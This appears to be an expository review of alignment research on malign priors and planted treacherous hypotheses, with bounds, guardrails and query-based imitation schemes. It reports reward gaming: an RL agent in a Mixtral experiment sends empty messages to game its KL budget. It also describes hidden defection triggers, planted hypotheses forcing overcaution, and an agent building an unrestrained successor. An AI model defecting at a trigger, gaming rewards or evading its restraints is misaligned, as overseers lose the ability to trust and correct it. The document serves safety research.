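Matolcsi (2024) claims in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the underlying argument is a simpler one about simulations. Kosoy, reviewing *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, likewise considers the details of the Solomonoff prior inessential. Kosoy thinks the danger arises for any learner that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough about what civilizations in other universes would do.

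The way the learner states its hypotheses affects their prior weight because the laws of physics alone don't predict what a camera records. A hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where the camera is and how to turn its physical state into data. The full length of this rule lowers the honest hypothesis's prior weight. Simulators who want to influence the camera's owner can copy its data to a place in their own universe that is easy to describe, which gives the planted hypothesis a shorter bridge rule.

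Kosoy illustrates this with a story about a mind that wizards summon to save their world. The mind wonders why it is itself and not, say, a milkmaid. Unlike the laws of that world, a simulation hypothesis explains this, because simulators would have much more reason to focus on a powerful newcomer than on a milkmaid.

Cole Wyeth was once sceptical of the malign-prior argument but partly accepted it in April 2025, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth's reason was that a learner using the Solomonoff prior doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under that prior, its data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a decision-maker on an inhabited planet. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers can leave out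 most of those bits.

Wyeth quotes a version by Wei Dai that compares the lengths term by term. Let *P* be laws of physics that both universes share, and let *I* be a universe's starting conditions. The lengths are roughly

$$\text{real planet: } K(P)+K(I_{\text{real}}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the planet})$$

$$\text{simulated planet: } K(P)+K(I_{\text{sim}}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the simulation})$$

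The simulators' technology isn't a separate term because it develops from the starting conditions. If the totals are about equal and the simulators run a trillion copies, the copies together outweigh the real planet by a factor of a trillion, or 40 bits. This assumes each copy is as easy to point to as the real planet. Singling out one of a trillion otherwise identical copies takes about 40 bits, which could cancel the whole advantage.

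Wyeth lists further obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes, have a lot of computing power and perhaps coordinate with rivals whose behaviour they can't compute. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference, though this loss may be slow, as it was for hypotheses that defect at a fixed step under a program-length prior. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", although the argument that it is malign has no obvious logical flaw.

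If simulation hypotheses are so much simpler, a learner may be right to believe them. Kosoy argued along these lines in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* but later retracted the claim. Christiano objected that the simplest algorithm for making good predictions might reason about which parts of reality are important, and that this would not be evidence that reality works that way.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, points out in the comments on Xu's essay that enough data should remove the agents' influence in any computable world. Every false prediction reduces their weight, so they can't keep using their influence without losing it. The guarantee fails if events depend on the learner's own predictions, since the world then contains something that no program can compute. Christiano adds that agents could save their false predictions for important decisions where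 the learner never gets feedback. The data would then never count against them, as with any trigger that is absent from training.

### Is the truth shorter than its imitators?

The debate about simulated agents concerns one way planted hypotheses could gain prior weight. Cohen and Christiano argued about the ratio more generally in the 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen's best guess was that the truth is shorter than any treacherous model, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also decide when and how to defect.

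Christiano replies that a part of a program can be longer than the program. Suppose the truth is a detailed simulation of a human. A short program could generate the code for that simulation and then run it. The simulation would be a subroutine of the short program, even though its own code is much longer.

One could then extract the reasoning the treacherous model uses to generate the truth and treat it as an honest model. Christiano says this step is the hard part. If it always worked, designers could choose the shortest model and would need no other defence. Cohen expects it to work, but studies other defences in case it doesn't. Cohen's argument is convincing for a hypothesis that consists of the true program plus an instruction to defect. It is less convincing for simulated agents, because their accurate predictions come from the agents' own reasoning.

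Even a tiny relative difference in length would be enough to cause a problem. Christiano's gap of 100 bits between trillion-bit models is one part in ten billion, and a difference of 0.01% would be 100 million bits. For neural networks, planted hypotheses would have little prior weight if dangerous predictors are as sparse as Bengio and colleagues argue.

A planted hypothesis could also overtake the truth by learning it. In Christiano's account, it finds the truth faster by using a better prior than the learner's. Suppose the truth takes 1,000 bits to write in the learner's programming language but only 800 in a better language. A 150-bit program might simulate an agent who predicts with a mixture based on the better language. By the log-loss bound, the agent's total log loss exceeds the truth's by at most 800 bits. Adding the program's 150 bits gives at most 950, compared with 1,000 for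 the truth, so the planted hypothesis ends up with at least 2⁵⁰ times the truth's posterior weight.

Cohen asked whether another treacherous model could overtake this one in the same way, and so on indefinitely. Christiano saw no reason to expect that, because the original gain came from correcting a bad prior.

Cohen also pointed out that a single model with an enormous weight can do little harm to a learner that asks for help, since one request is enough to stop its one defection. Christiano answered that if a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true model, adding up to 100 arbitrary bits to it should produce about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models no longer than the true one. If the added bits set the time of defection, these models can defect one after another.

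### Changing the prior

One response is to penalize running time. In the Speed Prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber describes in *The New AI*, the combined weight of everything that takes longer than time *t* to compute is at most proportional to 1/*t*. A program that needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps therefore gets a penalty of about 332 bits, more than enough to cancel a 100-bit head start. This would penalize simulated civilizations, which have to evolve, learn physics and study other universes before they can predict anything useful.

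But an honest program that simulates our universe would incur a similar penalty. A commenter on Wyeth's essay notes that a strict time limit would usually exclude our universe from the list. The learner would then have to rely on faster approximations, none exactly true, so guarantees that assume realizability would no longer apply to the real process.

Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that fast programs can be malign too. A fast way to classify images might be to search for a suitable neural network and then use it. Searching for the fastest suitable network could add more time than that network would save. The fastest program overall may therefore contain a network that is slower than necessary, which could use the extra computation to pursue a goal of its own.

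Xu also considers choosing the version of the prior at random, for example by basing the programming language on precise historical data. Agents who couldn't reproduce that history would not know which version to target, so they would lose the 20 to 30 bits they save by guessing it. This would not help against agents who can simulate history exactly, or against civilizations that coordinate to cover all the versions.

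Kosoy proposes a prior that makes bridge rules cheap for every hypothesis, in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. One samples a hypothesis from it as follows:

1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior, to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a number *n* from a distribution that often gives very large values.
3. Build a random machine with *n* internal states, to serve as the bridge rule.
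4. Pass the program's output through the machine.

The machine must be easy to run, but its description may be long. Simulators gain much of their advantage by shortening the bridge rule, so they should gain little once the prior allows for long bridge rules. Kosoy expects that one could prove a theorem to this effect, showing that two agents in the same universe with similar information reach similar beliefs.

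Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem with "giant" universes that run every possible computation. The physics of such a universe is very simple, and the bridge rule can then select whichever computation fits the data. Kosoy answers that a random machine is unlikely to contain the right selection rule. Selecting a program of *n* bits takes roughly *n* particular states, and a random machine with *m* states contains them with probability about *m*⁻ⁿ. With *n* = 50 and *m* = 1,000, selecting the program this way takes about 500 bits, while writing it directly takes 50.

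Christiano doubts that anyone can correct the prior in every respect that matters. Bridge rules are one weakness, but the programming language may also be a poor choice, and the prior does not account for which decisions are important. A remaining gap might be enough for an attacker. He would prefer a learner that notices whatever an agent inside one of its hypotheses has noticed, including the importance of a particular decision.

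Kosoy thinks most gaps would be harmless. A bias in the prior favours attackers from universes that fit the bias. Those attackers would tend to share it and target similar universes, so the bias would raise or lower the weight of the truth and its rivals together. This may be right for biases that attackers inherit from their own world, but an attacker who can study the learner's prior from outside could still recognize its flaws.

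Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism removes bridge rules from hypotheses. In the comments on Xu's essay, Kosoy says malign hypotheses would remain but would lose their "astronomical advantage in complexity". Christiano replies that consulting several leading hypotheses stops being useful once malign ones hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so it works only if the truth is within about 30 bits of them. Xu estimates that choosing the right users and decisions already saves the agents 30 to 40 bits, so removing bridge rules might not be enough.

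## Is it safe to act while planted hypotheses keep some weight?

A learner can act safely among planted hypotheses if it takes only actions that are safe according to the true hypothesis. It doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but it can check each action against every hypothesis that still has substantial weight. This protects the learner only if the true hypothesis is always among those it checks. Data may never eliminate the planted hypotheses, but they also rarely eliminate the true one, and a short proof gives a bound on how far its weight can fall.

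### How far the truth's weight can fall

Let $w_t$ be the truth's weight after *t* observations. When the next observation *x* arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by *p\*(x)/m(x)*, where *m* is the mixture's forecast. The inverse weight, $1/w_t$, therefore changes by the factor *m(x)/p\*(x)*. Averaging over the observations that the true process can produce gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\Big]=\frac{1}{w_t}\sum_{x:\,p^*(x)>0}p^*(x)\,\frac{m(x)}{p^*(x)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{w_t}$$

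because *p\** cancels and the mixture's probabilities add up to at most one. A quantity like this, which never rises in expectation, is a supermartingale.

In the three-hypothesis example, the inverse weight is 1.5 just before step 100. At step 100 it falls to 1 with probability 3/4 or rises to 3 with probability 1/4, so its average is still 1.5.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a supermartingale that never goes below zero has at most a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, sell it at that point and make an average profit, which is impossible. The inverse weight starts at 1/*w*, where *w* is the truth's prior weight. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

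$$w_t\ \ge\ \delta\,w\qquad\text{for every } t$$

For example, if the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, there is at most a one in 1,000 chance that its weight ever falls below about 2⁻¹¹⁰. This holds for any number of rivals, however they are designed and whenever they start giving wrong predictions.

The earlier pair of hypotheses that differ only on the first bit shows that the bound is nearly exact in the worst case. Suppose the truth has prior weight 0.01 and gives the first bit a 5% chance of being 1, while its rival gives it a 100% chance. Then there is a 5% chance that the first bit is 1 and the truth's weight falls to 0.0505 times its prior value. The weight stays there because the two hypotheses agree on every later bit.

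### The top set

The learner now needs a rule for choosing which hypotheses to consult. Cohen and colleagues use one in their work on imitation learning, where the hypotheses are about how a human demonstrator chooses actions. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier ones. Here is an example with five hypotheses:

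| Weight | Combined with all heavier ones | Fraction | In the top set at α = 0.05? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | No |

The top set has at most 1/α members, because the *n*th heaviest hypothesis holds at most 1/*n* of the combined weight of the *n* heaviest. It also includes every hypothesis with weight at least α, since the combined weight never exceeds one.

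If α is less than δ*w*, Ville's bound implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's weight stays above α at every step and the truth never leaves the set. Cohen and colleagues prove this for imitation, and Bengio and colleagues for predictions in general. With a prior weight of one in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, α must be below one in 20,000, and the set can contain up to about 20,000 hypotheses.

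### A bound on harm

Suppose each hypothesis also estimates the probability that an action will cause harm. As long as the truth is in the top set, the true probability can't exceed the highest estimate in the set:

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}\mid\text{action})\ \le\ \max_{i\,\in\,\text{top set}}P_i(\text{harm}\mid\text{action})$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every action the learner might consider. So if the learner rejects every action whose highest estimate is above 1%, the probability that it ever takes an action whose true risk is above 1% is at most δ.

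The mixture's estimate gives much weaker protection than the bound. Suppose shutting off a cooling pump has a 90% chance of causing damage, but a planted hypothesis gives that damage a probability of zero. If the true hypothesis's weight has fallen to 0.02 and the planted one has the rest, the mixture's estimate of the risk is 1.8%. With α = 0.01, both hypotheses are in the top set, so the bound is 90%.

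The mixture's estimate does give some guarantee, because it is at least the truth's weight times the true risk. Dividing this estimate by δ*w* therefore gives an upper limit on the true risk. But if *w* is one in 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the estimate must be below one in two million to guarantee a true risk below 1%. Bengio and colleagues prove a slightly tighter limit and warn that even this can be far above 1, which makes it uninformative.

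### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the harm bound in a simulated game where an agent pulls one of a slot machine's ten arms at each of up to 25 steps. Each arm has a visible list of ten random zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected value of the best arm's average reward, about 4.1.

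The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates after every reward. It tends to choose arms with high expected rewards, but a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit *C*. If the guardrail blocks every arm, the episode ends. The experiment compared four ways to estimate the risk:

- The "cheating" guardrail uses the true hypothesis, which a real learner wouldn't know.
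- The mixture guardrail uses the mixture's estimate.
- The top-set guardrail uses the highest estimate in the top set.
- The product guardrail uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and estimated risk.

The product rule comes from a theorem about independent data. Once the true hypothesis has the most weight, a rival can have a larger product only by predicting more risk, so the rule eventually never underestimates the risk. The game doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the agent's choices affect which data it sees.

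Over 10,000 episodes, almost no explosions occurred with the cheating guardrail when *C* was small enough. At *C* = 0.1 there were many, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. The mixture guardrail also prevented explosions at small *C* but often allowed them at larger values, and the agent generally earned less with it than with the cheating guardrail.

The top-set guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it used few hypotheses and rarely blocked anything, so explosions were frequent. Blocking less increased the agent's reward up to a point, but at *C* = 0.1 early explosions began to reduce it. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and both explosions and rewards were low. With intermediate values, it performed much like the mixture guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The product guardrail was about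 as cautious as the top-set guardrail with a low α.

The theorem's guarantee applies only to cautious settings of α. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so with δ = 0.05, α must be below 1/20,480. With α that small, the top set at the first step contains all 1,024 lists, including the one with ten ones. If that list were true, a typical arm would cause an explosion about 80% of the time, so the guardrail blocks such an arm before the agent has learned anything.

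Larger values of α may look safer than they are. In a separate test without a guardrail, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the highest risk estimate in the top set was at least the true risk. For large α, this happened much more often on average than the theorem guarantees, but the good average came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. A developer who tunes α by this average could easily miss the problem.

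### What the guarantee costs

An adversary who can't cause harm through the top set can still use the set to block useful actions. A planted hypothesis might match the true one except that it predicts disaster from an action nobody has tried. The guardrail then blocks the action, so no data ever contradict the prediction. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem and have no bound on how much it would hamper an agent. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

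Choosing α also requires an estimate of the truth's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight, but they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. If planted hypotheses start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the truth's weight, α must be below about 2⁻¹⁰⁴ for δ = 0.05. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be of little practical use because the top set could contain more than 10³¹ hypotheses, far too many to check one by one.

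The true hypothesis must also be on the list. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a main weakness of their results, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. In the earlier example of a fair coin and two false hypotheses about its bias, one of the two typically ends up with almost all the weight. The top set then contains only that hypothesis, and nothing guarantees that its estimate of harm is high enough.

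Any real system would have to approximate the top set, which Bengio and colleagues consider much harder than approximating the posterior. They also ask how to ensure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Such an agent could exploit a loophole that would almost never come up by chance.

### How an agent can amplify a small weight

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn high reward. The reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the designers want, so maximizing it can produce bad behaviour. To counter this, designers often penalize the agent for departing from a predictor of human behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. When *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* appeared in 2024, developers commonly trained language models this way.

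The penalty looks reassuring because it is infinite if the agent ever does something to which the predictor gives probability zero. But a Bayesian predictor rarely gives anything probability zero. If a planted hypothesis about human behaviour has posterior weight *v*, the argument behind the log-loss bound shows that an agent acting exactly as the hypothesis predicts has a total divergence from the mixture of at most

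$$\ln\frac1v$$

however long it continues. For a weight of one in a million, an agent can pay 13.8 nats and follow the hypothesis for the rest of its life.

This can happen even when the predictor is close to the human. Suppose the human never takes a certain action, but the predictor gives it a 1% probability. An agent that matches the predictor takes the action 1% of the time, so it has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the human.

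*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that under a program-length prior, suitable hypotheses always exist. Take any hypothesis about the human and add an instruction: once a certain event happens for the first time, search for a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and follow it. The extra instruction has length

$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(r)+d\ \text{ bits}$$

where *K(U)* is the length of a program for the reward, *K(E)* is the length of a program that recognises the event, *K(r)* is the length of a program for a number that sets the target reward, and *d* is a constant for the search code. Until the event happens, the new hypothesis makes the same predictions as the original, so its odds against the original stay at their prior value of at least 2⁻ᐞ. Since this is true of every hypothesis on the list, the altered versions together hold at least 2⁻ᐞ of the posterior weight.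 When the event happens, the agent can pursue nearly maximal reward at a cost of at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 200 bits, the total divergence from the predictor is 139 nats. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00014 nats per action, so a limit on the average might not constrain it at all. The agent can also imitate the predictor until a suitable event occurs, saving its allowed divergence for then.

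The bound doesn't depend on the amount of human data or on how safely the humans behaved. More data help only because more of the simple events will already have happened, so the events that haven't happened yet take longer to describe. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, because reaching a particular time step is itself an event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

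Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Even if the predictor were a perfect copy of the human, a small allowed distance would let the agent put some probability on a disastrous action that the human would never take. The paper proves that, under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely.

### The silent teacher

The paper tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model released in 2023. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the predictor the agent had to stay close to. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), instead of a penalty.

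With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student's reply was then usually empty too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. It used much of the budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral predicted more of them and continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on the same strategy but succeeded only some of the time.

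Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the total budgets fixed halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt a behaviour that the predictor would produce in only one of every 22,000 conversations. According to the paper, it is implausible that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who is talking to them. If so, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the behaviour of the people whose text Mixtral had learned to predict.

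This is good evidence that an agent can take a penalty once for starting a simple pattern and then continue it with little further penalty. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian, and because the theorem relies on reward maximization being simple to describe, whereas silence is a simple behaviour in itself. The harm was also mild.

### Two cautious alternatives

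One way to repair the penalty is to measure the agent's divergence from the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives each action, instead of from the mixture's probability. If the truth is in the set, these lowest probabilities are never higher than the human's own. The agent's divergence from the human is then no greater than its measured divergence, so a budget of 10 nats keeps it within 10 nats of the human. The agent also can't take any action that the human would never take.

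The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the learner can ask a human to act with the remaining probability. Nobody has found a practical way to compute these probabilities for a large model. The paper suggests that an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction, but expresses reluctance to rely on one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

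A commenter in an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that this kind of safety works only until someone wants an AI to do what humans can't. People can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria, for example, even if the cure involves steps no human would have taken. The paper accepts much of this, saying that the method would probably allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best a superhuman system could achieve.

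Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use small weights to restrain the agent instead. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow for a reward as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. When something happens for the first time, no data have ruled out hypotheses on which every later reward is −*L*. If these hypotheses have combined weight *q*, the agent's expected average reward is at most

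$$1-(L+1)\,q$$

A trusted mentor takes control whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below. If *L* is one million, a weight of two in a million is enough to trigger this. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is at least 2 to the power *K(E)* plus a constant, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes the event *E* before a mentor has. The designers don't have to know in advance what the event is, only that it has a short enough description.

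Each extra bit in that description doubles the *L* required, and a larger *L* makes the agent more cautious about everything new. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may also avoid a beneficial result that no mentor could achieve. Like the ideal Bayesian predictor, the agent is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without these restraints, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

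## How often must a learner ask for help to avoid being misled?

A learner can avoid being misled by planted hypotheses if it asks a trusted person whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. If the planted hypotheses' predictions differ from the truth at different times, the learner may need about 1/*w* queries, where *w* is the truth's prior weight. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, that is about 10³⁰ queries, even though the mixture's total error is at most about 69 nats. The learner can need far fewer queries if the planted hypotheses have little weight or if their predictions differ from the truth at the same times.

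### An imitator that acts only on agreement

Cohen and colleagues designed a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and works out for itself when to query. Its hypotheses are models of how the demonstrator chooses actions, given everything that has happened so far. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It finds the top set, which almost certainly includes the true model if α is small enough.
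2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives that action.
3. It chooses each action with that lowest probability.
4. With the remaining probability, it queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Only the demonstrator's choices change the models' weights, because the imitator's own actions are not evidence about the demonstrator.

Suppose the top set for a driving task contains the true model, a slightly inaccurate one and a planted one.

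| Action | True model | Inaccurate model | Planted model before its trigger | Imitator before the trigger | Planted model at its trigger | Imitator at the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Coast | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Query | – | – | – | 0.1 | – | 1 |

At its trigger, the planted model can force a query but can't make the imitator accelerate, because the true model assigns that action zero probability. The demonstrator then brakes or coasts, and the planted model's weight falls to zero.

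### The limit on queries

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of a query at step *t*. If the true model has prior weight *w* and there are |*A*| possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

This forces the query probability towards zero, but it doesn't limit the total number of queries. For example, if the probability at step *t* is 1/√*t*, the cubes of these probabilities add up to only about 2.6, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

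The cube arises because the imitator sees the demonstrator act only when it queries. The proof first bounds the sum of the squared disagreements in the top set of a learner that sees every observation. For the imitator, each square is multiplied by another factor of $\theta_t$.

The factor α⁻³ comes from bounding the error of each model separately. A mixture of the *n* heaviest models has a total squared error of at most 6/*w* + 3. Comparing this mixture with the mixture of the *n* − 1 heaviest isolates the *n*th model. If that model holds only a fraction α of the weight, its error can be about 1/α times as large as the mixtures' errors, which contributes a factor of α⁻² to the bound on squared error. The top set can contain up to 1/α models, which contributes the remaining factor of 1/α.

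The bound grows in effect as the fourth power of 1/*w*. It contains factors of 1/*w* and α⁻³, and α must be below *w* to keep the truth in the top set, so α⁻³ is more than *w*⁻³. Halving the truth's prior weight therefore multiplies the bound by about 16.

Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, then using the resulting weights as the new prior. If half the models confidently predict the wrong first action, one step of this nearly doubles the true model's weight. The method helps very little if each wrong model differs from the true one at a different step.

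### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Because a single wrong action can change everything that follows, Cohen and colleagues also compare whole histories. Let $p_d$ be the probability that some bad event happens within *t* steps if the demonstrator takes every action. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it happens when the imitator is running and the truth never leaves the top set. Their proof shows that

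$$p_i\ \le\ p_d\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{c}{p_i^{1/3}}\Big),\qquad c=(t^2 s)^{1/3}$$

where *s* is the right-hand side of the query bound. The number *c* is also a limit on the expected number of queries in *t* steps. It appears here because an action's probability with the imitator running is at most $1+\theta_t$ times what it would be under the demonstrator. The theorem assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

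If the demonstrator would never cause the event, the imitator never does either while the truth is in the top set. This holds however harmful the event would be, so the theorem doesn't require an upper limit on loss.

The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator might cause. As $p_d$ shrinks, the limit on $p_i$ falls very slowly, roughly like one over the cube of ln(1/$p_d$). Even if *c* were only 10, the theorem would guarantee a risk below 1% only for events with $p_d$ below about 7 × 10⁻²³. The proof also overestimates the risk. An imitator that queried at every step would behave exactly like the demonstrator, but the proof's factor of $1+\theta_t$ would let the event's probability double at each step.

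### A travel agency with half a million models

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by answering yes or no for each of four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator. A client quits once the recommendations are more than 100 times as probable under some other set of probabilities as under the client's preferred set.

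With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged 487 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit. Clients want a recommendation on three steps out of eight, so the imitator handled about 96% of the recommendations alone.

At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model assigned a probability of 2/9 to a certain combination of features for the second client. A rival model with about a four-millionth of the leading model's weight assigned it 1/9, so the imitator used 1/9.

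The theorem's bound is too loose to predict the number of queries. With 17 possible actions (16 combinations of features, or doing nothing) and a uniform prior over the models, the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 32,768 steps, that sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway, because each probability is at most 1.

A rough calculation gives a much closer estimate. Each observation provides, on average, a third of a bit of evidence to distinguish a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3, and a rival leaves the top set once it falls about 46.5 bits behind. That takes about 140 queries per client, or 420 for all three. The actual number is somewhat higher because the imitator must keep querying until the slowest of each client's four features is settled. By this calculation, reducing α to 10⁻²⁸ would only double the number of queries. However, the example has no planted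 models. Every wrong model in it errs regularly, so ordinary data quickly rule it out.

### One query per hypothesis

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano describes a case showing that a logarithmic number of queries is not always enough. A learner has *N* equally weighted models, one true and *N* − 1 planted, and faces *N* decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the planted models recommend the same catastrophic action, but the learner doesn't know which decision that is. On each of the others, one planted model recommends against the right action and the rest recommend it.

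At every decision, then, one model disagrees with all the others, and at one of these decisions that model is the true one. A majority vote would be wrong only at that decision, but that mistake would be the catastrophe. To be sure of avoiding it, the learner has to query on about *N* decisions. Cohen points out that the decisions aren't quite symmetrical, because earlier queries will have removed some planted models, but accepts the conclusion.

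The same number appears in "knows what it knows" learning, where a learner may abstain but must never be wrong. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes the simplest method, which is to predict only when all the surviving hypotheses agree. Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most *N* − 1 times.

Allowing a few mistakes reduces this number enormously. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites an earlier algorithm that makes at most *k* mistakes and abstains at most $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$ times. For *N* = 2¹⁰⁰, the limits are:

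| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 130 million |
| 9 | 10,240 |
| 19 | 640 |

This trade-off works very well for a spam filter but poorly against planted hypotheses, because an adversary would arrange for one of the permitted mistakes to be catastrophic.

Random behaviour need not make the number of requests for help quartic. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) considers *K* models that give probabilities instead of definite answers. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed chance of failure, its learner abstains at most on the order of *K* ln *K* times. With the travel agency's 531,441 models, an allowed error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 900 million abstentions, leaving out a constant factor. But that learner has an easier task because it sees every outcome, including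 those it predicts without help.

### Kosoy's two-phase algorithm

In Christiano's hard case, planted models have nearly all the prior weight. Vanessa Kosoy replied with an algorithm that needs far fewer queries when the planted models have less weight. Let ε be an upper limit on the planted models' total prior weight, and let δ be a lower limit on the true model's prior weight. The learner starts by discarding every model whose prior weight is below δ. Kosoy assumes that each model is deterministic and there are only two actions, 0 and 1.

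At each step, let $p_0$ be the total prior weight of the surviving models that predict 0, and $p_1$ the total for those that predict 1. The learner doesn't rescale these weights as it eliminates models. It then follows three rules:

- If $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$ by more than ε, or no surviving model predicts 1, choose 0.
- If $p_1$ exceeds $p_0$ by more than ε, or no surviving model predicts 0, choose 1.
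- Otherwise, query.

Planted models hold at most ε of the mixture's weight, so removing them could not reverse a lead larger than ε. The learner therefore makes the same choice it would have made with only the honest models, and Kosoy assumes that this choice is safe.

In the first phase, the surviving weight is much larger than ε. The learner queries only when the two sides are within ε of each other, so each answer eliminates nearly half the surviving weight. After log₂(1/ε) queries, at most 2ε is left.

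In the second phase, a query may eliminate only one model. But every remaining model has a weight of at least δ, so the learner can make at most 2ε/δ more queries. The total number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

| Planted weight ε | True weight δ | Queries in the first phase | Most queries in the second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | 20 | 2,048 |
| 2⁻⁹⁹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 990 | 2,048 |
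| 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 900 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

A tiny prior weight for the truth is therefore acceptable as long as planted models don't have much more. Christiano accepted that this settles the question for deterministic demonstrators, but thought it quite possible that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also noted that the learner may have to run about ε/δ models to make each prediction, while an efficient learner would usually run only one.

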